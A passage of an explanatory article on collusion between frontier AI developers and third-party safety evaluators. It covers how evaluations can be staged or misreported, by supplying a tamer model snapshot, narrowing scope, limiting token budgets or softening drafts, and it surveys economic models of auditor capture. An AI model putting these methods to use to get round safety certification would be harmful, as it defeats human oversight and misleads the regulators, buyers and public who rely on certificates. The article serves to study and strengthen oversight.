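# Collusion between AI developers and third-party evaluators in safety certification

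## What collusion between a developer and an evaluator would be

In a third-party safety evaluation, an organisation that did not build an AI model tests the model or examines its developer's safety practices. Developers of frontier AI, the industry's term for the most capable systems, use these evaluations to support their claims that a model is safe to release. They often summarise the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The evaluators include non-profit research groups, commercial testing firms and government institutes. An evaluator's statement that a model or practice meets a requirement is a certification when a regulator, court, insurer or customer relies on it.

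The argument for outside evaluators is that the company deciding whether a model is safe enough to ship also wants to ship it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest and notes that it puts pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, as saying that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Governments want outside evaluators too. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European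 Union.

But an outside evaluator can also have a conflict of interest, meaning that it would gain from a particular finding, whether or not this changes its judgement. For example, it may hope for another contract or early access to the next model. An evaluator is independent if it is free of ties and pressures that could influence its choice of tests, its findings or its decision to publish.

Collusion between a developer and an evaluator is coordination, by agreement or unspoken understanding, through which they mislead those who rely on a certification. It may involve money or other side payments, such as a job, prestige or a role in testing the next model, but none of these is essential. To count as collusion, both sides must expect readers to come away with a false belief about something that matters to them, and each must act in the expectation that the other will cooperate.

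A stricter definition would require an explicit agreement, which would be easier to prove. But it would probably miss much of the collusion it was meant to cover, because two organisations that work together every few months have little need to write such agreements down. A looser definition, which counted any evaluator with a client to please as colluding, would include the whole industry.

### From first contact to the regulator's desk

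The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of frontier AI companies. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members use outside assessors or have considered using them, since no agreed standard existed. An assessor may confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or checking the whole argument from test results to safety claim. It may use its own methods to test how robust a claim is, including attempts to break the model's safeguards. It may also supplement the developer's staff where they lack expertise or time. The Forum says outsiders bring fresh methods and specialist knowledge, and help most when a model nears a danger threshold or when the subject is highly specialised or classified. The report does not cover assessments of regulatory compliance, the kind that would lead to a certificate.

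A developer might claim, to use the Forum's example, that its model cannot meaningfully assist with the development of biological weapons. The developer chooses an evaluator, from what the Forum concedes is a small pool, and decides when to bring it in and how deep the evaluation goes. Collusion could start before any test exists, if the developer looks for a lenient evaluator and an evaluator advertises its leniency. The two then agree on a contract that covers pay, confidentiality and who may publish what. Making the fee depend on a pass would be a crude form of collusion, and OpenAI's account of its own practice, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), rules it out. Brundage and colleagues doubt that such a rule is enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding.

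Next, the developer and evaluator agree on which dangers to test for, which product to test, and how many weeks to spend. Every evaluation leaves something out, often for lack of time or money. The omission is collusion when both sides know where the danger probably lies, such as in the version of the product that can search the web and run code, and agree to test something else.

The developer then hands over a model, and the right version depends on the test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, rerunning the developer's tests may require a near-identical model, an attack on safeguards requires representative safeguards in place, and a search for underlying abilities may work better on a version with limited safety training. Developers sometimes supply several versions. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reports that it gave outside assessors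 both early checkpoints of its o3 model (snapshots taken during development) and the final launch candidates. A mismatch between the tested and released models therefore proves little by itself. A colluding developer could supply a tamer snapshot, and the evaluator could deliberately avoid asking whether it matches the released model.

A developer and an evaluator could make a dangerous model look harmless without faking any numbers, simply by limiting how much text it may process during testing. A model's score depends on its budget of tokens, the units of text it may process, and on its harness, meaning the tools, prompts, memory and retries around it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyberattack exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved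 by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. The playbook also cites METR, an evaluator that estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time the task would take a human. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after reviewers excluded successes that the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks. In both cases the evaluators worked honestly and disclosed what they had done.

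The parties could also collude by choosing a bad test. The Forum warns of biology tests that measure general knowledge of microbes when the claim is about making a weapon, and of tests so difficult that they miss dangers within a user's reach. The parties also need a threshold, the score at which a result counts as dangerous, and they can most easily adjust it in their favor once they have seen the results. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors register their questions, metrics and criteria for success in advance.

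The developer reads the evaluator's draft for legitimate reasons, to catch factual mistakes and spot secrets. OpenAI reviews and approves its assessors' publications on both grounds. But a developer can also use this review to ask for milder wording. Brundage and colleagues want the developer's objections and the auditor's answers put on record. Where the public gets only a summary, they want the auditor to attest that it is fair, though a colluding auditor would do so even if it were not.

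The regulator who finally reads the report may have no access to the model. By then the developer may have updated the model, and a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The developer and the evaluator can both profit if the certificate stays in force after the model has changed, and they only need to say nothing about the change.

Collusion can occur before the result, as a staged evaluation, or after it, as misreporting. A staged evaluation is a test designed so that a pass reveals little about the system in use, because the scope is narrow, the model version is different or the budget is too small. Misreporting is omitting, softening or falsifying what the evaluation found. Staging is harder to catch because every sentence in the report can be true. If a second party repeats the tests, a procedure called a back-check, a falsified result will not reappear. A staged result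 will, because the repeat uses the same narrow scope and model version, unless the second party gets the released system and chooses its own tests.

### Producing facts and vouching for evidence

An evaluator can produce new facts by running its own tests and reporting what the model did, or it can judge whether a developer's evidence supports the developer's conclusion. In a LessWrong post, Buck, who works at the research group Redwood, calls these two jobs fact generation and evidence analysis, and finds it odd that widely cited papers on AI auditing conflate them. He classifies the dangerous-capability tests run by METR and the UK AI Security Institute as fact generation, and METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk as evidence analysis.

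OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, shows why a developer might ask evaluators only to vouch for its own tests. To estimate the worst that a malicious user could do by retraining the model for biological or cyber attacks, OpenAI did that retraining itself. It then asked outside assessors to criticise its methods and results, saying that few organisations outside the major laboratories had the infrastructure to repeat the experiment. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

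BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a blog post from an audit firm, explains that the assurance standard ISAE 3000 separates the roles of the party responsible for a subject, the measurer, the client who commissions the engagement and the practitioner. The standard allows one organisation to hold several of these roles. For gpt-oss, OpenAI was in effect the responsible party, measurer and client, and outsiders provided only a critical review.

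Collusion would take different forms in producing facts and in vouching for evidence. To collude in producing facts, a developer and an evaluator have to stage a test or misreport a result, and another team with the right model and access can in principle run a better test. An evaluator that vouches for evidence has no test result of its own for others to rerun. It can collude just by declaring the evidence adequate while knowing of a gap, which outsiders cannot see if the evidence is confidential. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering" for conclusions that rest on facts the report does not state. He does not mean it as a criticism, since the purpose is to inform outsiders without exposing commercial secrets. Still, the arrangement depends heavily on the evaluator's honesty, and it may come to depend on it more, because Buck suspects that outsiders will generate only a small part of the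 relevant facts in the period when the risks matter most.

### Error, deception, capture and secrecy

A misleading certificate has several possible causes, and most of them involve no collusion.

| Cause | Does the reader end up with a false belief? | The developer | The evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Yes | Believes the result | Believes it, after competent work |
| Incompetence | Yes | Usually believes the result | Believes it, though a competent evaluator would not |
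| Deception by the developer alone | Yes | Knows the truth and hides it | Does not know |
| Capture | Often | May believe the result | Believes it, with standards that have drifted |
| Legitimate confidentiality | No | Withholds details for a stated reason | Tells readers that something is missing |
| Collusion | Yes | Knows | Knows, and acts with the developer |

The rows differ mainly in what people knew, and a published report is poor evidence of that. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to adopt the sharp distinction that financial auditors draw between error and fraud. Their four proposed assurance levels rank audits by how much a sceptical reader can trust them. At the lowest level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value and would miss any intentional concealment. At the second-highest, several auditors have full access for years and would catch most concealment,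 but "multiparty collusion" could still escape them because the scheme assumes that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues think the highest level, which is meant to withstand determined cheating, is infeasible today. Deeper access helps protect an honest evaluator from being deceived by a developer, but it does much less about an evaluator who sees a problem and doesn't report it.

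Capture occurs when an evaluator gradually comes to favor the interests of the developer it examines, without any deal between them. A captured evaluator believes what it writes, having worked beside the developer's staff and adopted their sense of which flaws are serious without noticing. Readers are no better off than under collusion, but the threat of punishment does little to deter people who think they are doing their job properly.

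There are often good reasons for secrecy. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues for giving outside evaluators access to a model's internals, and recommends non-disclosure agreements, among other safeguards, against the resulting risks of theft and tampering. The UK AI Security Institute summarises a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure", under which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold weapons-related datasets and techniques for defeating safeguards. The proposal, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, also asks evaluators to state explicitly which contexts their results apply to. On this basis, an evaluator may withhold dangerous details as long as the reader can tell that something is missing and how far the conclusion applies.

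### Four invented cases

The definition is easier to judge on examples. Suppose again that a developer claims its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons.

An evaluator that agrees to test only the plain chat version of a product, without web search or code, is not colluding if it states on the first page that its result does not cover the product with those tools. The evaluation may be of little use, and a regulator might be right to send it back, but the reader knows what it covers. If the developer's press release then drops the caveat, the developer alone is misleading people. The evaluator becomes a party to this only if it sees the press release and, by an understanding with the developer, lets its name remain in it.

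Suppose an evaluator agrees to test a model without its tools and leaves that restriction out of its report. Readers will assume that the pass covers the product they can buy, which includes the tools. If the evaluator omitted the restriction because it seemed obvious, the evaluator was careless. But if the evaluator and the developer both understood that the danger lay in the tools and that stating the scope would undermine the pass, they colluded to stage the evaluation and misreport it, even if neither ever said so.

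The hardest case to classify is one in which an evaluator softens a finding after the developer comments on the draft. The draft says the model gave usable guidance on four of ten laboratory steps, the published version says it showed some relevant knowledge, and the evaluator would like to test the developer's next model. If the developer complained and both sides understood that access was at stake, this is collusion, with access as the side payment. If the developer asked for nothing and the evaluator softened the wording on its own for fear of losing access, it is misreporting under a conflict of interest, and the developer may not even know that it received a favour. If the evaluator had come to feel that "usable" was alarmist after years of hearing so, it is capture. If the developer showed that the guidance was wrong on most of those steps, the milder sentence is the more accurate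 one. Because the published text is the same in all four cases, only the drafts and the correspondence could distinguish them, and outsiders seldom see those.

In the last case, the developer sends the evaluator a snapshot with stricter refusals than the model it is about to release. The evaluator notices but runs the tests anyway and certifies the release by name. This is collusion that combines staging with misreporting, because both parties know that the certificate describes a model the public will never use. If the evaluator had missed the swap, only the developer would be deceiving anyone, and the evaluator would be one of its victims. The certificate would look the same either way, so finding out that the wrong model was tested would not establish who knew about it.

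### Who relies on the result, and who is harmed

Regulators are one of several audiences for an audit. Brundage and colleagues expect companies and public agencies that cannot test a model themselves to rely on a shared assessment when they buy one. Insurers would use audits to decide whom to cover and on what terms, and investors would use them to judge a developer's risks. A business that adopted an audited model might later cite the audit in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. Any flaws in the model also carry over into the products that other firms build on it.

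A false certificate costs these readers money and leaves them exposed to dangers they thought someone had checked. The worst harm may fall on people who never saw the certificate, such as the patients of a hospital that an attacker shuts down with the model's help. Careful developers also lose business advantages. Brundage and colleagues describe a market in which responsible firms pay for safety work while less cautious ones make similar claims for less, and a certificate that both can obtain removes the reward for the extra effort. Even the colluding developer loses a chance to find safety problems it could fix. Tests by the British and American government institutes before release have found problems that developers then fixed, and a staged test is unlikely to find any.

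## What economic models say about when an inspector sides with the inspected

In the 1980s, economists began to model collusion between inspectors and the firms they inspect. The early models were about regulators and accountants, and later ones covered credit-rating agencies. These models reduce an inspection to who knows what and who can pay whom. Economists can use them to work out how much an inspector must gain from honesty before a deal with the firm stops being worthwhile, but not how often collusion happens.

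### Three parties and a finding that one of them cannot see

Much of this work descends from Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In its model, a principal wants to know something about an agent but lacks the time or skill to find out, so it hires a supervisor who has both to investigate and report. In AI certification, the principal would be a regulator, the supervisor an evaluator and the agent a developer. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) adapted the model to a regulated monopoly, with the US Congress as principal and a government agency as supervisor.

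In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm knows whether its technology is cheap or costly to run. The agency discovers the truth with some probability and otherwise learns nothing. Congress sees only the agency's report and the firm's costs, prices and output. The model assumes that the agency can prove or hide a finding but cannot invent one, so it can lie only by claiming that it looked and found nothing. This is also the most tempting lie for an AI evaluator, because a clean report typically states that the tests found no dangerous capability.

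A firm with low-cost technology gains when the inspector's lie hides its low costs from Congress, which then has to leave it extra profit. That profit is the firm's stake in the report. An AI developer's stake would be whatever it loses from an adverse report, such as the revenue lost when a release is delayed.

Congress moves first and announces what the agency will earn for each possible report. The firm and the agency, who both know the finding, can then agree on a side payment, which changes hands after the agency reports. No court would enforce a contract to hide evidence, yet the models assume that both sides keep their word. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) defends this assumption with David Martimort's result that repeated dealings can take the place of enforcement, and that the difficulty of relying on them acts like a tax on the side payment.

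### The price of silence

Side payments tend to lose value on the way. Laffont and Tirole regard cash bribes as uncommon, since they expose both sides to legal sanctions. Firms more often influence officials with the hope of a later job, with friendly relations, or by refraining from public criticism of the agency. Such favours may cost the firm more than they are worth to the person who receives them. If the firm has to spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency a benefit worth one dollar, then a share of 1/(1 + λ) gets through. The agency has no reason to accept a deal when the following holds:

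reward for an adverse report ≥ the firm's stake × the share of a side payment that gets through

The reward is the difference between what the agency earns for proving the problem and what it earns for reporting nothing.

In a hypothetical case, an adverse report would cost a developer $100 million, and each dollar the developer spends on favours is worth 30 cents to the evaluator. The developer would spend up to $100 million to avoid the report, so the evaluator could receive at most $30 million in value. If the regulator pays the evaluator $30 million more for an adverse report than for a clean one, no deal benefits both sides. If it pays only $20 million more, the developer can spend $70 million on favours worth $21 million to the evaluator, and both gain.

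The regulator owes this reward only when the evaluator proves a danger. If one model in ten is dangerous and the evaluator detects half of the dangers, the regulator pays the reward in one evaluation out of twenty, an average of $1.5 million per evaluation. An evaluator that didn't mind risk would accept a base fee $1.5 million lower in return for the chance at the reward, so honesty would cost the regulator nothing extra. A small non-profit with salaries to pay could hardly agree to that. In Tirole's original paper, collusion does the principal no harm if the supervisor is indifferent to risk, and the supervisor's information becomes worthless if the supervisor cannot bear any risk.

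In AI evaluation, the developer often chooses the evaluator and sometimes pays it, so a $30 million reward for reporting bad news is hard to imagine. In Tirole's model, the principal sets the supervisor's pay. When no one in AI certification has that role, as is often the case, no one can offer the reward the formula requires.

Laffont and Tirole's remedy is to reduce the stake. In their model, Congress gives the firm weaker incentives to cut costs, which leaves it less profit to protect by hiding the truth. As a result, consumers face higher prices and lower output. A comparable rule for AI might let a bad report narrow a release instead of blocking it. If that cut the developer's stake from $100 million to $40 million, the necessary reward would fall to $12 million. But the developer would also have less reason to avoid building a dangerous model.

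Fines on the developer, by contrast, can make collusion harder to prevent. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, study shareholders who rely on an auditor to check a manager. They find that a heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe he may offer and the cost of preventing collusion. In the invented case, a $50 million fine for a dangerous model would raise the stake to $150 million and the necessary reward to $45 million. A legislature that raises penalties for developers without changing the evaluator's position could therefore make collusion more attractive.

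Laffont and Tirole's model gives little reason to expect pressure from safety campaigners to offset pressure from developers. The model includes environmentalists who want the firm to produce less. Output falls when Congress does not know the firm's costs, so the environmentalists would pay the agency to hide proof that the costs are high, while the firm would pay it to hide proof that they are low. The two pressures add up, and Congress has to reward the agency for reporting both kinds of proof. The AI equivalent would be an evaluator that describes a clean result as inconclusive because its donors favour delay.

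Bribes never occur in this model, because Congress does at least as well by designing rules that prevent them. Laffont and Tirole call attempts at capture "the tip of the iceberg" and regard the rules meant to prevent them as the larger, hidden part. If they are right, a clean record is only weak evidence that a certification scheme faces no threat of collusion, though it doesn't suggest that anyone is colluding.

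### Jobs, and deals made before the test

The share that gets through depends on the kind of favour. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show why a firm may prefer offering a future job to paying a bribe. A bribe has to stay secret, but hiring is public, so a firm that hires lenient regulators shows those still in office that it rewards leniency, without making an explicit promise. They find that letting regulators take industry jobs, on conditions that depend on what the regulators reported, is usually more efficient than banning such moves.

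A developer can also pay an evaluator not to look for problems in the first place. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts a side payment to stop monitoring, which resembles a staged evaluation. According to the paper, the principal can ignore this kind of deal if monitoring is inexpensive and likely to produce information. An evaluator in that position gives up a lot by not looking, because it has a good chance of earning the reward.

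Evaluations of frontier models are usually expensive. Suppose an evaluator would receive $30 million for reporting a danger and has a one-in-twenty chance of finding one. Its expected reward from searching is $1.5 million. If a serious search costs $2 million and the evaluator has to cover it from a fixed fee, it would do better to run an easy test even if the developer offers it nothing. A regulator that wants a serious search therefore has to pay for the search as well as reward the evaluator for reporting dangers.

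### Future fees as a hold on the evaluator

An evaluator can have a reason to please a developer even if the developer has offered it nothing. Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, explained why in two 1981 papers. One of them defines audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng call this one of the two most cited definitions.

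Because the probability is joint, it equals the chance of detecting a danger times the chance of reporting it once detected. An evaluator that detects 90% of dangers and reports half of those has a quality of 45%. A less skilled team that detects 60% and reports them all has a quality of 60% and would serve the public better. AI evaluators compete most visibly on technical skill, which is only one of the two factors.

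DeAngelo's account of the second factor starts from the cost of changing auditors. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) reports that she saw auditor and client as a bilateral monopoly, in which neither can replace the other without loss. An auditor that already knows a client's systems can do next year's audit more cheaply than a newcomer, so it earns a profit on later audits. Auditors competing for a new client expect this profit and bid below cost for the first audit. The winner recovers its loss only if the client stays.

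Suppose an evaluator expects a profit of $0.4 million a year from one developer for the next ten years. At a discount rate of 10%, $1 a year for ten years is worth $6.14 today, so the relationship is worth about $2.5 million. The evaluator risks this sum whenever it writes an adverse report. The developer spends nothing extra to create this pressure, because it was going to pay somebody for evaluations anyway.

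The same profits can keep an auditor honest if they come from many clients. An evaluator with ten equally valuable clients is certain to lose one of them if it issues an honest adverse report. If it issues a false report, it keeps all ten unless the lie is exposed, in which case it loses them all. The false report therefore has the larger expected loss if the chance of exposure is more than one in ten, or more than one in four for an evaluator with four clients. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms are more trustworthy because they have more to lose. *Does Size Matter?* found some support for the role of reputation, in that auditors reported more conservatively on larger clients.

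### When reputation is enough

Strausz examined the same trade-off in a market for certificates. In each period a new producer arrives with one product, whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Buyers would pay exactly what the product is worth but can't see its quality until they have used it. A certifier charges a price p to measure the quality and announce the result, and the measurement costs the certifier c. Producers with quality above 2p buy the certificate, and the rest sell uncertified at the average value of uncertified goods, which is p.

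A producer with a poor product would like a certificate that claims perfect quality. It would pay up to 1 − p for one, the gap between the price of a perfect product and an uncertified one. If the certifier sells it the false certificate, buyers discover the fraud once they use the product and never trust that certifier again. The certifier therefore stays honest if

λ(1 − p) ≤ δ(1 − 2p)(p − c) / (1 − δ)

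Here λ is the share of the bribe that reaches the certifier (Strausz uses the letter differently from Laffont and Tirole), and δ is the value today of a dollar in the next period. The left side is the bribe's value to the certifier, and the right side is the profit from all later periods of honest work. Suppose measuring costs nothing and λ is 0.3. A certifier that charges the ordinary monopoly price of 0.25 earns 0.125 per period, and the largest bribe is worth 0.225 to it. It stays honest if it values a dollar next period at 64 cents or more today. If the whole bribe reached the certifier, that threshold would be 86 cents.

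In Strausz's model, honest certification requires high fees, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose for profit alone. Raising the fee slightly above the monopoly price hardly changes the certifier's profit, but it leaves some decent products uncertified. Uncertified goods therefore sell for more, so a producer with a poor product will pay less for a false certificate. Honesty is also easier to sustain when one certifier has the whole market, because it has the most future business to lose. When certifiers in the model compete on price, one ends up with all the work.

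This also explains why a market might want outside certifiers. Suppose five producers take turns selling, and each tries to build its own reputation for honest claims. Each sells only once every five periods, so it must value next period's dollar at 92 cents or more to resist cheating. A certifier that serves all five risks its future business with all of them each time it lies, but can collect a bribe from only one at a time.

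Strausz suggests that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which made American accounting firms separate auditing from consulting, may have made capture more likely by reducing the profits an honest auditor can expect. DeAngelo, by contrast, sees profits from future work as the danger, because the two models differ on who can take those profits away. In Strausz's main model, each producer appears only once, so no client can punish the certifier for honesty and only buyers can end its business. DeAngelo's auditor faces the same client every year, and that client can punish it. A frontier AI evaluator is much more like DeAngelo's auditor, because a developer it criticises is likely to release another model within months.

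With the invented figures, side payments of $30 million would outweigh the evaluator's reputation unless it had at least $30 million of future profits at risk. At $2.5 million per client, that takes twelve or thirteen clients. This assumes that false certificates are always discovered. Stolper, who models a certifier that does issue inflated certificates, points out that buyers in Strausz's model detect every inflated certificate afterwards. If readers discovered only one false certificate in five, the evaluator would need $150 million of future profits at risk to stay honest.

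A certifier can also lower the temptation by disclosing less. *Informational opacity and honest certification*, by Pollrich and Wagner, shows that a less precise disclosure rule limits the bribes a certifier can extract. In Strausz's market, a false certificate of perfect quality makes a product worth 1. If the certificate stated only that quality exceeds one half, buyers would expect the average quality of the passing products and pay 0.75, so a false certificate would be worth less. The advantage is doubtful for AI, because a plain pass hides the scope and test conditions that a reader would need to recognise a staged evaluation.

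### Second auditors and secret pay

Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 paper is best known for adding a second auditor. The shareholders have an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who is expensive but never colludes. Even occasional external audits are useful, because the manager gains nothing from bribing the internal auditor if the external auditor then finds the problem. The chance of an external audit therefore lowers the bribe he is willing to pay. In AI certification, the internal auditor would correspond to the evaluator that the developer chose, and the external auditor to a team that repeats some of the evaluator's work.

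The weak point in Kofman and Lawarree's model is that it assumes the second auditor can't be corrupted, without deriving this from anything about external auditors. In AI, a government institute may come closest to meeting that assumption, but it needs developers' cooperation to test models before release, and it could lose that cooperation.

In another group of models, the principal tries to make the side deal hard to negotiate. In *Making Corruption Harder* (2018), by Juan Ortner and Sylvain Chassang, the principal randomly varies the monitor's pay and keeps the amount secret from the agent. The agent then doesn't know how large a bribe the monitor will accept, so the monitor will reject some of its offers.

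Suppose that the developer with $100 million at stake faces a regulator that picks the evaluator's reward for reporting a danger at random between zero and $30 million and tells only the evaluator. The developer can make one offer, and its best choice is a favour that costs the developer $50 million and is worth $15 million to the evaluator. The evaluator accepts if its secret reward is less than $15 million, which happens half the time, and otherwise reports the danger. If the regulator had instead announced a fixed reward of $15 million, the same amount on average, the developer could always outbid it for slightly over $50 million, and the evaluator would never report the danger.

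von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018), in *Sweet Lemons*, go further and show that mechanisms which create this kind of ignorance between supervisor and agent can defeat collusion completely. The result depends on the secret staying secret. An evaluator and a developer who trust each other could simply compare notes. The evaluator has a reason to exaggerate its reward to get a better price, so the developer may not believe a bare claim, but it would believe a signed contract. The regulator would have to promise the money in a way that the evaluator can't prove to anyone else.

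### How shopping among honest evaluators misleads

A developer can obtain a misleading certificate by commissioning several evaluations and publishing only the most favorable one, even if no evaluator lies or softens a finding.

Suppose three honest, equally accurate evaluators each score a model's safety, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Each score is correct on average, but the highest of the three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the truth, where a standard deviation measures the typical size of one evaluator's error. This gap grows with the number of evaluators. The last column of the table is for a model whose true safety is one standard deviation below the pass mark.

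| Evaluators commissioned | Average excess of the best score over the truth, in standard deviations | Chance that at least one passes an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% |

A reader can correct for this by subtracting 0.85, but only if they know that the developer hired three evaluators. Only the developer is deceiving anyone here, and the evaluator whose score it publishes may not know that it was the most generous of the three.

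Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp applied this reasoning to credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In their model, the rating agencies are unbiased, but the sellers of securities choose which ratings to disclose. This choice has little effect for simple assets, because the agencies mostly agree. As assets become more complex, honest ratings vary more and the highest becomes more misleading. AI systems must count as complex assets by this measure. Two honest evaluators might well disagree on whether to count successes gained through shortcuts. That decision more than halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4.

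Developers gain less from shopping among evaluators when the evaluators share errors. If half of the variance in three evaluators' errors comes from a common source, such as a test they all use, the average advantage from choosing the best score falls from 0.85 to 0.6. But the shared error is in every report, so reading more reports doesn't remove it.

Shopping also pressures evaluators to be lenient. *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models a market in which sellers buy only the most favourable ratings, agencies can attract business by understating risk, and some investors take ratings at face value. More competition among agencies can make this market work worse, because it gives sellers more opinions to choose from. Ratings inflation is most likely in booms, when more investors are trusting and an agency runs less risk of a failure that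 would damage its reputation. Strausz reaches a similar warning about competition by a different route, and both results give reason to doubt that a larger supply of AI evaluators will by itself make certificates more reliable.

Sellers can also apply to certifiers one after another. *Fear of Rejection, Tiered Certification, and Transparency* identifies conditions under which sellers first apply to a demanding certifier that does not disclose rejections, then to a less demanding one if they are rejected. Confidential evaluations let an AI developer do the same without harming its reputation, because readers of the second evaluator's certificate never learn about the first evaluation.

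### A model of AI regulatory markets

Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled AI certification directly in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They consider regulatory markets, a proposal in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies buy oversight from competing private regulators. The model uses evolutionary game theory, so companies and regulators gradually copy whatever is working for others instead of calculating the best strategy in advance.

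Bova and colleagues warn that paying private regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can remove their reason to invest in better tests. Companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how closely regulators are looking, and once they behave well under close scrutiny, regulators have few bounties left to earn. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected.

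In Tirole's model, the supervisor receives a bounty for an adverse report. This does not reduce effort, because the chance of discovering the truth is fixed and the supervisor only decides whether to reveal it. Bova and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether anyone makes the effort to look. A real scheme would face both problems, and the remedies conflict. Steady pay supports the search but gives an evaluator that has found a danger no extra reason to report it. A bounty provides that reason but does not support the search, and it might also encourage false alarms. Tirole excludes these by assuming that nobody can invent evidence, but AI evaluators can invent it quite easily, for example by choosing a test that exaggerates a danger.

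Vigilant incentives avoid some of this conflict, because an evaluator that hides a danger risks losing its pay, just like one that never looked. They work only if the government can discover the unreported danger. Their theoretical advantage over bounties therefore depends on how good the government's own information is, and private regulators appeal to governments largely because that information is poor.

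### Where frontier AI fits the models badly

The calculations about reputation assume that an evaluator has many clients, so losing one matters little. But only a few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that specialises in them could lose a quarter of its business with one adverse report, and it can't easily replace the client. Strausz's advice to concentrate certification in one body would help by leaving developers with nowhere else to go. But a body that depended on a handful of developers for access to models would still have reason to keep each of them content.

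Many evaluators also care about more than money. Some are non-profits whose staff chose the work because they worry about AI, and such people may refuse any bribe. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) models a principal that can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, so to deter collusion it has to reward both kinds for refusing a bribe. Suppose nine evaluators in ten would report a danger whatever bribe they were offered. A regulator that pays $30 million for each adverse report then spends $300 million on ten reports, nine of which it would have received anyway. The regulator might reasonably tolerate some risk of collusion and spend the money on better tests.

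Yet an evaluator's sense of mission can also make side payments cheap for a developer. The economic models assume that a dollar spent on favours delivers less than a dollar's worth to the recipient. Early access to a new AI model may instead be worth more than it costs. It might cost the developer $100,000 of staff time and be worth $2 million to a research group that believes its work on that model could prevent a disaster. The group can tell itself, perhaps correctly, that a softer report now will let it do more good later. A regulator would miss this if it looked only for money or relied on the evaluator's good intentions.

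Every reputation model also assumes that some event can expose a false certificate. In Strausz's model, buyers learn a product's quality by using it. An AI model's dangerous abilities may become apparent only when someone misuses them, which may happen years later or never. If an attacker uses a certified model to plan a crime, investigators may never learn which model it was. Even if they do, they would have to show that the evaluator should have found the ability in the version it tested. When harms are rare and hard to trace, an evaluator can sell false certificates for a long time without losing its reputation, and an honest evaluator gets no credit for the disasters its reports prevented.

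## Experiments on auditors' incentives and judgement

An experiment can show whether changing who hires auditors or how they earn their fee affects what they report. To identify false reports, researchers also need to know what an honest report would have contained. Economists studying pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat got this information by sending a second team to measure the same chimneys and drains.

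### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants. A scheme that the state's High Court introduced in 1996 requires plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant in the category studied hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent their report to the plant and the Board.

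On paper, the rules were strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could keep a client for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Yet regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The Board reviewed most of them as a formality, and industry had gone to court to abolish the scheme, arguing that the Board did not follow up on the reports. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time, but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements, and their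 clients are unlikely to have thought they had.

The researchers drew up a provisional list of 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly assigned half of them to new rules. They then removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, applying the same criteria to both groups. This left 233 plants under the new rules and 240 under the old ones, most of them textile factories.

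A plant under the new rules had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.

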